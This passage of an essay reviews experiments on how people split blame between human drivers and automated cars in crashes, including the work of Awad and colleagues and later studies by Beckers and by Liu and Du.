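The presence of a human seems to have reduced the blame on the machine. In the second study, a fully automated car that failed to swerve received a blame score of 75.6, compared with 48.5 for a car that failed to correct a human driver.

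Studies 4 and 5 had the same set-up, so the fall from 10.7 points to 2.6 was probably due to who took part. The first four studies recruited people through Mechanical Turk, an online platform for paid tasks, and the fifth is a better guide to the American public. Its result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference is small, with all the average ratings for human and machine between about 66 and 70. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may be too lenient with carmakers when both driver and car fail. A difference of 2.6 points is weak support for that, and the award of punitive damages in the Tesla case suggests the opposite. However, that jury also heard evidence about how the company had behaved, which was not part of the invented crashes in the studies.

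Later experiments had mixed results. In 2022 Niek Beckers and colleagues in the Netherlands found that people mainly blamed the driver of a partly automated car, even when they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. This is close to what Elish describes and the judgement that Inagaki and Sheridan call unwise. But in four experiments with 1,045 people, Peng Liu and Yong Du found that participants judged a crash more harshly when the automation had caused it than when the human had. The findings may be compatible, since Liu and Du compared crashes caused by either the human or the automation, whereas Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the human more when both had failed.

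In experiments by Awad and colleagues, participants blamed the car more than the human only when the car wrongly overrode a human driver. The researchers expect such crashes to alarm the public, which would give carmakers another reason to intervene too rarely. Soft protection depends on drivers correcting mistaken overrides, but the researchers worry that drivers may learn not to, because the blame will then fall on the machine.
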